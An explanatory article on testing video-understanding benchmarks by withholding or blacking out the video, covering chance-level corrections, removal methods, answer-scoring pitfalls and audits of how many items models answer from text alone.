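# Testing video benchmarks by removing the video: how it is done, how test items are split, and how the results are misread

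## What does removing the video from a video benchmark test?

A video benchmark is a set of questions about video clips that researchers use to measure how well an AI model understands video. The model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Treating that score as a measure of video understanding assumes that the model gets its answers from the video. Often it doesn't need the video, because the wording of the question, the answer choices or general knowledge may be enough. To check, researchers ask the model the same questions without the video, or with empty frames in its place, and compare the two scores.

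The test is easy to run, and its result is a single number. But that number is relevant to several questions, and much of the confusion in this field comes from treating them as the same question.

### What the model receives

Most current benchmarks use multiple choice. An *item* is one question with its clip, answer options and key (the correct answer), and the wrong options are *distractors*. *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a widely used example, has 900 clips, from 11 seconds to an hour long. Each clip has three questions with four options each, for a total of 2,700 items.

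*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design for a video language model. A vision encoder turns a sample of the clip's frames into numerical features, a small connecting network compresses each two-by-two block of features into one *visual token*, and a large language model processes those tokens in the same sequence as the tokens (word fragments) of the question and options. Google's *Video understanding*, part of the documentation for its Gemini models, gives one frame per second as the default sampling rate, although some newer Gemini models can also choose which parts of a clip to load. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that no encoder can recover an event from a frame outside the sample.

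Google Cloud's *Video understanding* lists 70 tokens per frame as one default setting. At that rate and one frame per second, the average Video-MME clip, which lasts about 17 minutes, comes to roughly 71,000 visual tokens. The question and its four options together average only 36 words, but that text alone is enough to answer many of the items.

### Scoring with and without the video

In the *sighted condition*, the model receives the question, the options and the real video. In the *blind condition*, it receives the question and options but no usable visual content. Some researchers leave the video out, while others send a *blank video*, whose frames are black or otherwise empty. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) uses a blank clip because it keeps the input format of a normal video, so the test removes the visual content without also removing the video input.

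*Blind accuracy* is the share of items that a model answers correctly in the blind condition. It means little until one compares it with the *chance level*, the accuracy expected from picking options at random. For N items, where item i has kᵢ options:

chance level = (1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + … + 1/k_N) / N

Chance accuracy is 25% if every item has four options. Many benchmarks have items with different numbers of options, so chance has to be averaged over the items. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) calculates it this way for six benchmarks and reports 37.3% for QBench-Video, whose items have two to four options. A blind accuracy of 40% would therefore be 15 points above chance on Video-MME but less than 3 points above chance on QBench-Video.

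The *visual gap* is sighted accuracy minus blind accuracy, for one model on one set of items.

An invented example shows how these quantities fit together. A model takes ten four-option items twice, once sighted and once blind, with these results:

| | Right when blind | Wrong when blind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when sighted | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Wrong when sighted | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

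On the ten questions, sighted accuracy is 70%, blind accuracy is 40% and chance is 25%, so the visual gap is 30 points. The gap is a net figure, because with the video four wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. Three gains and no losses would have produced the same gap.

### Does the benchmark need video?

This question concerns the whole set of items. In the example, the model scored 40% where guessing would average 25%, but ten items are far too few to show that some contain a *textual cue*, meaning anything in the question or options that helps a model answer without the video, including facts it already knows. A model guessing at random and independently on every item would get four or more of the ten right about 22% of the time. On 1,000 items, guessing would practically never produce 40%.

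The larger result would establish that a model can answer part of the benchmark without seeing anything, which Piercy and colleagues call "non-visual solvability". They add that this doesn't identify the cause. The model may have used general expectations about the world or flaws in how the options were written, or it may have encountered the items during training.

A benchmark that rewards watching the video can also have a blind accuracy above chance. *Moment-Video* (2026), a test of brief visual events, reports text-only scores, and removing the video lowers the scores of the six models tested by between 9.4 and 20.9 percentage points. The video therefore contributes to the total score, but these drops don't identify which of the 1,000 questions depend on it.

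### Does this item need video?

A *video-requiring item* is one whose answer nobody can establish without the video. A blind run shows only whether a particular model answered the item correctly on a particular occasion (*blind-correct*) or incorrectly (*blind-wrong*). A model can guess the right answer to a video-requiring item, and it can also get an item wrong that could have been answered without the video.

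Suppose one of the ten items asks "What does the woman do after she cracks the eggs?", with the options "whisks them in a bowl", "puts them back in the carton", "paints a fence" and "boards a train". The model answers correctly without the video, as anyone would. Another item asks for the colour of the second bowl. Without the video, the model picks blue, which is correct. Nothing in the text points to blue, so the model was lucky and the item still requires the video. A third item shows the Eiffel Tower at night and asks "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open?" General knowledge is enough to answer it, but this model lacks that fact and gets the item wrong without the video.

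*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) calls an item "text-only answerable" when a model answers it correctly without visual content, and "visually grounded" otherwise. By these definitions, the blue bowl item is text-only answerable and the Eiffel Tower item is visually grounded, but both labels are wrong. More elaborate sorting rules are meant to reduce such errors.

Blind results for single items can still flag items for someone to check. *ReXSonoVQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about ultrasound procedures, states two separate purposes for its text-only condition. The overall score gives a baseline for judging what the video adds. Each item that a model solves without the clip also goes back for revision, because its wording may give the answer away.

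### Does this model use video?

The model answered three of the ten items correctly both with and without the video. The table doesn't show whether, when it had the video, the model found those answers in the frames or took them from the text. The three items would fall in the same cell whether the model ignored the video or inspected every frame. A blind run shows what the model can do without the video, so it can't show whether the model ignores the video when it has it.

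Comparing conditions item by item helps a little. In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, Lee (2026) counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, then subtracts each item's black-screen score from its sighted score. The result is −1, 0 or +1, and the mean over all items equals the visual gap. In the example, four items score +1, one scores −1 and five score 0. The zeros include both the three items the model got right in both conditions and the two it got wrong in both.

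Models differ in how much they gain from the frames. On 462 items from the benchmark MVBench, Lee found that InternVL2-8B was more accurate than Qwen2-VL-7B with the real video (p = 0.0003), but found no reliable difference between them when black screens replaced it (p = 0.53). This doesn't show that the two models are equally accurate without the video, but the blind scores alone would have hidden InternVL2-8B's advantage with it.

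There is also evidence that models don't always use the frames they are given. *Position* (Moezzi, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer-generated clip of a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging steel balls, in which the last ball stays still after the impact. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the ball swinging out, as it would in a real cradle. This is a single clip, chosen to make a point, but its frames contradict what would normally happen, so the model's answer provides evidence about whether it used the video in a way that a blind score does not.

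### Text-only baselines before large language models

Researchers were withholding the video well before chatbots could accept video. Maharaj, Ballas and colleagues (2016), in *A dataset and exploration of models for understanding video data*, built MovieFIB from the narration tracks that describe films to visually impaired viewers. They deleted one word from each sentence, and the model had to fill it in without a list of options. Chance accuracy is therefore close to zero, while always answering "her", the most frequent missing word, would have been right on about 4% of the training items.

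A model trained on the sentences alone reached 34.4% on the test set. The best model in the main comparison, which also used features from still frames and motion, reached 35.7%. From those two figures, one might conclude that the clips were hardly necessary.

Maharaj and colleagues also tested crowd workers on a sample of 569 items. The workers got 30.2% right with the sentence alone and 68.7% with the clip. The video therefore helped people answer the items, even though the 2016 models gained almost nothing from it. Without the human comparison, the models' failure to use the video would have been mistaken for a flaw in the benchmark. Maharaj and colleagues also explain why the text-only model beat people who saw only the text. Professional describers write in a particular style, which the model had learned from nearly 300,000 training examples but which was new to the crowd workers.

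In *FIBER*, Castro, Wang and colleagues (2021) later objected that single-word blanks are too easy to guess. Their benchmark blanks whole noun phrases, because a verb is often easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, as in "A woman ___ in the pool". They also observed that models generally scored high on multiple-choice video tests without the visual input.

Work on still images had found the same weakness. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) examined a popular dataset of questions about photographs. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading further, scored 87%. This was partly because the question writers could see the picture, and people tend to ask whether there is a clock tower, for example, when there is one. A language-only model scored 48.2%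 on this dataset, compared with 60.4% for the best model that had the images.

The remedy was to pair each picture with a similar one for which the same question had a different answer. Workers looked for these second pictures but could not find a suitable one for 22% of the questions. A model without the images cannot tell the two pictures in a pair apart, so it must get the question wrong for at least one of them. The language-only score fell to 41.4% on the balanced set.

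Two groups ran the equivalent test on pure text in 2018. In natural language inference, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues gave a system only the hypothesis. It still did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets. On SNLI, the largest, it scored 69%, compared with 34% for the most common label. The researchers urged dataset builders to report such a baseline routinely.

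Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, obtained 67% on SNLI with a simple word-based classifier that was not given the premise. They traced some of the cues to the workers who wrote the items, who often used words like "nobody" or "never" when asked for a contradiction. The researchers then split the test items into "easy" ones, which the classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three systems that were given the premise as well scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on the cues, but the split alone does not support so strong a conclusion. On items where the simple cues had failed, 72.7% is more than twice what guessing among three labels would give. It is hard to see how a system could score that high without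 using the premise a good deal, unless it had found subtler cues.

Two papers from 2022 used a milder form of removal, which takes away the sequence of frames but leaves visual content in place. Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, trained a probe that selects one frame from an unordered handful and answers from that frame alone. It scored 93.2% on the benchmark MSR-VTT-MC, against 92.1% for the best video model they compared. On NExT-QA, a benchmark designed to test causes and sequences of events, it scored 49.2%, against 49.7% for one established video model. The same month, *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2022) reported that models trained on single frames could match the state of the art on a range of datasets. These tests are narrower than a blind run, because an item can need a picture without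 needing a video.

### Why the test came back

In the studies from 2016 to 2018, researchers trained a separate model on the text alone, and its score measured how much of the answer key could be learned from the dataset's wording. Today's video models are built around a large language model, so their scores without video also reflect general knowledge and skill at eliminating implausible options, even if they never trained on the benchmark. Researchers can also test the same model with and without frames, which makes it tempting to treat the result as proof of whether that model uses video.

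The models' design gives some reason for concern. Moezzi and colleagues argue that image encoders process frames separately and the connecting module compresses their output, so the language model often receives little information about change over time and fills in the likely course of events.

Benchmark designers knew that models could answer some questions from the text alone, and they tried to filter those questions out. Fu and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the Video-MME questions as text and sent back the ones it could answer for revision, such as one about the biggest achievement of Argentina's number 10 in 2022. They reported that the model's accuracy was under 15% when it was given only the questions. This is below the 25% chance level, either because the filter had removed the questions the model could answer or because the model had to answer without seeing the options. The paper's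 description fits both explanations.

Zhang and colleagues argue that filters of this kind become less effective as models improve. In their runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 58.2% of Video-MME items correctly without the video. Model progress is probably not the only reason, however. GPT-4o, which Fu and colleagues had already evaluated in the original 2024 paper, scored 47.0% in the same test, so a filter based on one model's failures had left many items that another model of the time could answer without the video.

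## How is the video removed, and does the method change the score?

To remove the video, Piercy and colleagues send only the question and options, Lee sends a black clip as long as the original, and others have tried noise or unrelated footage. When Piercy and colleagues compared leaving the video out with blacking it out, scores differed by about four points at most. The wording of the prompt and the program that reads the model's answers can change scores far more, in some cases by about 30 points.

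### What each design leaves in place

The simplest design is to leave the video out. Piercy and colleagues use the same request for the blind and sighted tests, except that the blind one has an empty list of frames. The model gets no visual tokens, and it can't tell whether the clip lasted ten seconds or an hour. Plain text is familiar input for a system built around a language model, but a question about "the video" with no video attached is less so, and some models refuse to answer it.

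Black frames avoid that mismatch because the model still receives a clip. Lee makes a solid black video with the same duration and resolution as the original and samples both at one frame every four seconds, up to a limit of 32. This keeps the number of visual tokens the same, but it also preserves the original clip's shape and, up to a point, its length. Any clip of 128 seconds or more reaches the limit, so a model given only the frames couldn't distinguish a three-minute clip from an hour-long one. Length alone will seldom answer a question, but it could rule out an option such as "after about 40 minutes".

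A researcher with access to a model's internals can also set the vision encoder's output to zero. This keeps the number of visual tokens the same but, unlike a black frame, doesn't give the language model the features of a dark, uniform image. A row of zeros may not correspond to any picture, so the language model may never have processed anything like it in training. Outsiders also can't use this method on models they can reach only through a company's servers.

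Random noise also keeps the token count, but it isn't interchangeable with black frames. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, gave the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B real, black and noise clips and measured how much each replacement shifted the model's probabilities for its next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. With a neutral prompt, the divergence from the real clip was 4.27 for black frames and 1.98 for noise. Black frames therefore changed this model's output more than noise did, although both are irrelevant to the question. The measurement doesn't show which is the better stand-in for having no video.

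An average frame, which takes the mean colour of many frames at each pixel, can leak information about a clip if it is made from that clip's own frames. It keeps the clip's overall colour and brightness, which may be enough to answer whether a scene takes place at night. An average over the whole benchmark reveals nothing about a particular clip.

The remaining option is to send the clip from another item. The model then gets ordinary video, with the same token count if the two clips are equally long. But the clip contains misleading evidence. If a question asks for the colour of a car and the substituted clip happens to show a red one, the model may choose "red" for that reason. Mismatched clips are therefore better for testing whether a model uses the frames than for measuring how well it can answer from the text alone.

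These designs all concern the picture, but sound and subtitles reach the model separately and can reveal the answer even when the screen is black. One Video-MME item asks why a man is angry, and the answer is that a woman called him "moonpie". Zhang and colleagues point out that the cause is in the dialogue, so a transcript would be enough. They withheld the subtitles along with the video, and Piercy and colleagues silenced the soundtrack of their black clips.

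### Withheld against black video

Piercy and colleagues ran both designs with Gemini 3.6 Flash on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The two blind scores differed by at most 4.1 points on any benchmark, and by at most 2.8 points on all but QBench-Video. For comparison, restoring the real video raised accuracy by 25 to 46 points.

They ran the no-video condition five times, which shows roughly how much the score varies between repeated runs. The table compares the single black-video run with the mean of those five runs.

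| Benchmark | Items | Black video minus no video (points) | Spread of the five no-video runs around their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 4,996 | +2.2 | −0.3 to +0.7 |
| EgoSchema | 500 | +0.8 | −1.2 to +1.4 |
| LVBench | 1,549 | −2.8 | −1.3 to +0.7 |
| QBench-Video | 868 | +4.1 | −1.8 to +1.2 |
| Perception Test | 454 | −0.6 | −2.1 to +1.0 |
| Video-MME v2 | 3,200 | −0.2 | −0.3 to +0.2 |

The black-video score falls within the range of the no-video runs on EgoSchema, Perception Test and Video-MME v2, but outside it on the other three benchmarks. The removal method therefore probably affected the score on those three, though only slightly and not always in the same direction.

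The largest difference, on QBench-Video, may arise because a black screen can itself suggest answers to questions about picture quality. The benchmark asks about clarity, brightness and distortion, among other things. One item asks how clear the characters in the video are, and the correct answer is "Very poor", which also fits a black screen because no characters are visible. This is only a guess, and testing it would require comparing the two sets of answers item by item.

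The comparison is also limited because Piercy and colleagues sampled the black clips at 0.1 frames per second, against one frame per second for most of the real videos. At these rates, the model gets 60 frames from a ten-minute black clip and 600 from a real video of the same length. The result shows that a sparsely sampled black clip has much the same effect as no clip, but it doesn't show what happens when the model gets as many black frames as it would real ones.

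Lee's results are some evidence that the frame rate matters little. On 100 Video-MME questions about temporal reasoning, the black-screen accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed between 35% and 38% at seven rates from 0.5 to 24 frames per second. But with so few questions, the test could miss a real difference of several points. Lee's published code also samples at most 32 frames per video. If that limit applied in this experiment, the four fastest rates all produced the same 32 black frames, because even the shortest Video-MME clip reaches the limit at four frames per second.

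Individual answers can also change while the total stays about the same. When Lee heavily compressed real videos, each of three models went from right to wrong on between 25 and 32 of 600 answers and from wrong to right on about as many, so the total changed by no more than five. If black and withheld video differ in the same way, the choice between them will hardly affect a benchmark's blind accuracy but could change which items count as blind-correct.

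### Blank clips of different lengths

Sethuraman and colleagues varied the length of the blank clip. Their benchmark, REVEAL, includes questions about cooking videos, such as which step came first or last, whose wording suggests the usual order of the recipe. When every frame is black, the correct response is an extra option for declining to answer. REVEAL's blank-video scores therefore measure how often a model declines when it has no visual evidence, rather than its blind accuracy.

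With ten-second blank clips, people always gave that response. GPT-5-nano did so 56.8% of the time, four open models between 14% and 18%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9.3%. With 45-second clips, Gemini's figure fell to 1.0%, and Sethuraman and colleagues think the growing number of empty visual tokens may be the cause. GPT-5-nano stayed at about 56%, but it received the same number of frames at both lengths, so its stable score doesn't show that additional blank frames are harmless.

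In an ordinary blind run, the model has to choose one of the original options, so the fact that Gemini declines less often as the clip gets longer would affect blind accuracy only if clip length also changed which option it chose. REVEAL's blank-video score doesn't measure that.

The kind of replacement affected scores much more than its length did. Sethuraman and colleagues also paired the cooking questions with unrelated everyday footage, where the right response is to report that the action is absent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 9.3% with ten-second black clips to 72.4% with unrelated ones, while GPT-5-nano's fell from 56.8% to 27.8%. When models can decline to answer, switching from black frames to mismatched clips can therefore reverse which model appears more cautious.

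### Does an unfamiliar input distort the result?

If accuracy drops when the video is replaced with black frames, noise or zeroed tokens, the cause may be the missing information or a kind of input that the model never saw in training. Sara Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019 about tests that delete parts of an image to find out which parts a classifier relies on. To address it, they retrained the model on images with the same parts missing and then measured its accuracy again.

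The text-only baselines of 2016 to 2018 already met that standard. But a blind run is supposed to measure what an existing model does with the text, and you can't measure that with a retrained model. Outsiders also can't retrain a model like Gemini.

How serious the objection is depends on the conclusion being drawn. Suppose a model scores 45% on four-option items with black frames. Confusion about the frames can't have helped it pick the right options, and would normally have lowered its score towards the 25% expected from guessing, or lower if it refused to answer. The 45% is therefore good evidence that the text helps, and the model might be able to score even higher from the text. This reasoning fails if whatever replaces the video happens to suggest the right answer, as black frames may do on QBench-Video.

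The visual gap is more easily distorted. If black frames disrupt the model, the blind score is too low and the gap is too wide, so part of the video's apparent contribution is actually the effect of an unusual input.

The comparison by Piercy and colleagues is the best reply so far. An empty list of frames and a black clip are unusual in different ways, yet they led to nearly the same scores. If black frames had badly confused Gemini 3.6 Flash, its scores should have been consistently lower with the black clip than with no frames, but they were higher on three of the six benchmarks. The comparison covers only one model, however. Both conditions also ask about a video that the model can't see, so they could distort the scores in the same way, and the comparison wouldn't detect that.

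Sethuraman and colleagues faced a similar objection in a different experiment, where each frame showed only thin strips of the scene and models failed to put the pieces together. As a control, they cut still images into quarters and showed the quarters either one after another, as a four-frame video, or together in a two-by-two grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 out of 100 on the video and 76 on the grid, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4 on the video and 48 on the grid. The researchers argue that a general weakness with unusual input would have lowered both scores.

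That argument isn't conclusive, because the grid restores something close to an ordinary picture, while a video that reveals one quarter at a time must be rare in any training set. But blind tests can use the same approach, which is to keep the information constant, vary how it is presented, and see whether the score changes. That means trying at least two different empty inputs.

### Refusals and forced choices

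A refusal normally counts as a wrong answer, so a model that declines to guess can look as if it gained nothing from the text. Zhang and colleagues' usual blind prompt asked the model to pick the most likely answer using its knowledge and common sense, but two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, often refused. For these models, they added that the video and subtitles were unavailable, that the model must choose the most plausible option and guess if unsure, and finally, "Do not refuse to answer."

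With the stronger prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 41.4% on Video-MME. The benchmark's designers had reported less than 15% for the same model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to refusals. Refusals could produce a score that low. If the model is right on 41.4% of the questions it answers and refusals count as wrong, it would have to refuse nearly two-thirds of all questions to score 15%.

The new score also makes it unlikely that the designers' filter explains the low figure, because the same model could still answer 41.4% of the finished benchmark. The answer options might still explain it, because Zhang and colleagues supplied them and the designers may not have. Their run changed the prompt and possibly the options, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Separating them would require running the same items with the same options under both prompts and counting the refusals.

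A forced-choice prompt adds encouragement to guess, which isn't part of a normal sighted run. If only the blind prompt contains it, the visual gap reflects both the missing video and the changed instructions. Zhang and colleagues also used the stronger prompt only for models that would otherwise refuse, so their blind scores for different models don't all come from the same wording.

Letting a model decline to answer can change its score just as much. In the experiment with thin strips, Sethuraman and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the extra option "Cannot determine from the video". On 196 questions about temporal order and related matters, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 40% right without the option and 8% with it. GPT-5-nano fell from 31% to 19%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 6%. These clips still contained visual information, so the figures aren't blind accuracies, but the option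 could have a similar effect in a blind run. If it is never the correct answer, adding it to a four-option item also lowers the expected score from random guessing from 25% to 20%.

### Reading the answer

Even when a model chooses an option, the scoring program may not recognise it. On QBench-Video, Piercy and colleagues scored one set of blind outputs twice. The scorer released with the benchmark gave 17.3%, far below chance, and a more permissive one gave 50.8%. The scores differed because 562 of the 868 answers were a letter in parentheses, such as "(B)", and the released scorer accepts only the bare letter.

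The two scores correspond to about 150 and 441 correct answers. If the whole difference comes from the parentheses, the strict scorer rejected about 291 correct answers. In that case, about 52% of the answers in parentheses were right, compared with 49% of the rest, so the format had almost nothing to do with whether the model had chosen correctly.

Piercy and colleagues' own scorer first looks for a bare label. If there isn't one, a second language model reads the output and returns either one valid option or "none", preferring an explicitly stated final answer. A "none" counts as wrong, so a failed extraction can't add a correct answer. A misreading still could, for instance if the second model mistook an option mentioned in passing for the final answer. This risk is probably greater in blind runs, where a model may explain that it can't see the video and then discuss several options.

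Using different scorers for the real-video and blind conditions is especially harmful. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 74.7% on QBench-Video with the real video and the permissive scorer. Subtracting the permissive blind score gives a visual gap of 23.9 points, but subtracting the strict blind score would give 57.4.

Limits on output length can have the same effect. Lee allowed the four models tested through online services at most 16 tokens per answer. That is enough for a letter, but a model that first comments on the black screen might reach the limit before giving one.

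Researchers then have to decide how to handle empty or unreadable outputs. In Lee's main Video-MME analysis, Qwen2-VL-7B gave no valid answer to 53 of 600 questions. Lee counted these as wrong when calculating the visual gap but excluded them when comparing two models item by item. Both choices are defensible, but they produce different scores. Random guesses on those 53 four-option questions would have added about 13 correct answers, raising the score by roughly two percentage points.

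Technical failures can leave the two conditions with different items. In Lee's frame-rate experiment, InternVL2-2B couldn't process any of the real clips at four frames per second but did process 42 of the black ones. It scored 33.3% on those 42, but there was no score on real clips to compare that with.

### What a paper has to report

Lee's description is among the more complete ones, down to the colour value of the black frames, and comes with code and results for every question. To repeat a blind run, a reader needs to know:

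- what the model received in place of the video, and the length, resolution, sampling rate and frame limit of that input in both conditions;
- whether any audio, subtitles, timestamps or other text about the clip remained;
- the full prompt for each condition, including any instruction to guess and any option to decline;
- the exact model version, the date of the run, the randomness setting, the limit on output length and the number of runs, since a company can update a hosted model without anyone outside noticing;
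- how the scorer extracts an answer, and how many refusals, unreadable outputs and technical failures occurred in each condition;
- whether those cases counted as wrong or dropped out of the calculation;
- the model's raw output for every item in both conditions, so that others can apply a different scorer without running the model again.

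## How many questions can be answered without the video, and from what cues?

On most of the well-known video benchmarks tested in 2026, strong models answered between a quarter and two-thirds of the items correctly without the video. Random guessing explains some of these correct answers. To find the source of the rest, researchers have hidden or changed one part of the text at a time.

### Blind scores beside chance

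Zhang and colleagues gave seven models the questions and answer options from three benchmarks, without the video or subtitles. The benchmarks were Video-MME, which covers general video understanding, and Video-MMMU and MMVU, which ask about expert or college-level subjects.

| Accuracy without video (%) | Video-MME | Video-MMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
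| GPT-5-mini | 45.2 | 37.9 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.7 | 44.3 | 55.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

Every score is at least 20 points above chance. The largest margin is on Video-MMMU, where Gemini 3.1 Pro got 61.1% right even though most items have about ten options. Models don't need training on images to beat chance. GPT-OSS-120B, which can process only text, scored 45.0% on Video-MME, about the same as GPT-5-mini.

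Zhang and colleagues conclude that 40–60% of the questions in these benchmarks can be answered from text alone. This estimate is somewhat too high because it includes questions answered correctly by lucky guesses.

The six benchmarks on which Piercy and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash have chance levels from 12.8% to 37.3%. A fair way to compare them is the share of above-chance accuracy that the model keeps when it loses the video:

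share kept = (blind accuracy − chance level) / (sighted accuracy − chance level)

On EgoSchema, a set of five-option questions about three-minute first-person clips, this share is (47.6 − 20.0) / (80.6 − 20.0) = 27.6 / 60.6, or about 45%. On Perception Test it is (37.8 − 31.6) / (82.6 − 31.6) = 6.2 / 51.0, or about 12%. The other shares in the table are calculated the same way.

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Blind (%) | Sighted (%) | Share kept (%) |
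|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 47.6 | 80.6 | 45.5 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 49.4 | 74.7 | 32.4 |
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 | 30.4 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 40.4 | 84.1 | 26.1 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 68.2 | 25.1 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 37.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 |

Subtracting chance greatly changes how much of a test a model appears able to answer without the video. On Perception Test, the blind score is 46% of the sighted score, but guessing would produce most of those correct blind answers because the items have so few options.

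Like any blind result, the share kept doesn't show where the model got its answers when it had the video. It also depends on how well the model does with the video. A blind score of 40% on four-option items gives a share of 25% if the sighted score is 85%, but 50% if the sighted score is 55%. A benchmark can therefore seem to depend less on the video because the model is bad at using video.

### An audit of 115 benchmarks

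In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test on 115 English multiple-choice benchmarks that don't require sound. They sampled 300 items from each benchmark, or used every item if it had fewer. To get a reference score with the video, they normally gave Gemini 3.5 Flash 32 frames per video.

They then tried to match that score with methods that received increasing amounts of information. Methods at the option level had only the answer options or the most common position of the correct answer. The text level added the question, and the pool level added other items from the same benchmark with their answers. Later levels added some visual content, such as a single frame or shuffled frames.

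In their terms, a benchmark "breaks" at the first level where the best method comes within five percentage points of the reference score. Five points is roughly the margin of error for accuracy on 300 items.

Of the 115 benchmarks, 35 broke before any method received a video frame: 17 at the option level, 13 at the text level and 5 at the pool level.

A break can occur because the reference model scores poorly, even if the text doesn't reveal the answers. If the reference model scores only 29% on four-option items, random guessing, at 25%, comes within five points of it. Song and colleagues say that breaks at the option level were especially common where the reference score was close to chance. A stronger sighted model, or one given more frames, might raise the reference score enough to undo some of these breaks. The breaks at the text level are more convincing, because on most of those benchmarks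 the reference score was far above chance.

Benchmarks vary widely in how many questions a model can answer without the video. VAU-Bench has 251 four-option items, and one model got 96.0% of them right without the video and 94.4% with 32 frames. Adding the frames turned five wrong answers right and nine right answers wrong, so the model's score without the video was slightly more than 100% of its score with it. On UCF101-AD, whose items have 11 options, the score without the video was 7.3%, just below chance (9.1%).

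### Are newer benchmarks easier to answer blind?

Song and colleagues found that 19% of the benchmarks released through 2024 broke before any frame was shown, compared with 34% of those released in 2025 and 2026. Their published counts break down as follows:

| Release date | Benchmarks | Broke on options | Broke on question text | Broke on other items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through 2024 | 26 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
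| 2025–2026 | 89 | 13 | 12 | 5 | 30 |

With only 26 older benchmarks, the overall difference could be chance. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives p = 0.23, so a difference at least this large would appear about 23% of the time if release date had no effect. For the text and pool levels combined, where the counts are 1 of 26 and 17 of 89, p is about 0.07. That is more suggestive, but those two levels were combined because the rise showed up there, which weakens the evidence.

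Song and colleagues suggest that using language models to write or refine questions and answers may be the cause. A language model might word a question so that another model can infer the answer, and might leave recurring patterns in the options. They didn't test this, and their results only partly fit it. If machine-written options had made answers easier to guess, a larger share of the newer benchmarks should have broken at the option level, but the share was about 15% in both periods.

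Scores without the video haven't risen steadily. The median margin over chance was 14 points for benchmarks from 2023, 8 for 2024, 21 for 2025 and 13 for 2026. The topics that benchmarks cover may also have changed. Benchmarks about reasoning and knowledge tend to be answerable from text alone, so a shift towards them could produce the same pattern no matter who wrote the questions.

Zhang and colleagues suspect the same of machine-written questions, based on a popular training set that contains both video and image questions. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each question ten times without visual input. It was right at least once on 74.5% of the video questions but only 33.4% of the image questions. They attribute this gap to heavier use of language models in writing the video questions. But the set mixes multiple-choice and free-answer questions, and ten guesses at a multiple-choice question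 will usually include a correct one. If a larger share of the video questions are multiple-choice, that alone could explain much of the gap.

A direct test would have people and language models write questions about the same clips, then compare the blind scores on the two sets.

### What kinds of cue are there?

Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions that models answered blind into four types:

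- The wording hints at the answer. One question asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, and the answer is that it becomes more colourful.
- Outside knowledge is enough. Asked what a person relies on for support while descending a cliff, a model can answer "a rope" because that is what climbers use.
- The wrong options are implausible. One question asks where a person is pouring cooking oil, and the options are the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok.
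- The model imagines a likely video. Asked what a cat is doing, it answers that the cat is grooming itself, which happens to be correct.

Among the questions that GPT-5-mini identified as answerable from text, those that rely on outside knowledge were the most common type on Video-MMMU and MMVU. This makes sense, since both benchmarks test academic subjects.

The types overlap. Ruling out the sink and the floor takes knowledge about cooking, and so does knowing that decorations are colourful. The fourth type may be little more than a good guess, because cats often groom themselves but the model would be wrong whenever the clip showed one doing something else. The types describe how a model could have reached an answer, but finding out which cue it needed requires removing cues.

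### Hiding one part of the text at a time

#### Options without the question

Song and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 only the answer options. It did significantly better than chance on 78 of the 115 benchmarks, by up to 63 points.

One of the worst cases was ExAct, which asks models to choose the expert comment that fits a video of someone performing a skill. Given only the five options, without the video or the question, Claude picked the right comment on 240 of 300 items (80%), where guessing would give 20%. In one item about shooting a basketball, the four wrong comments each give advice and then a reason for it, while the correct one gives only the advice and is the only one that says "participant" instead of "player". A model can spot the odd one out without knowing anything about basketball. Adding the question raised the score only to 81.3%.

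#### Simple rules about words and length

Piercy and colleagues tested five fixed rules for answering the questions without any model: choose the option that shares the most words with the question, the longest option, the shortest, the one most similar to the other options, or the one least similar to them. The best rule for each benchmark beat chance by between 2.9 and 9.7 points. These margins are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best rule for each benchmark after seeing the results.

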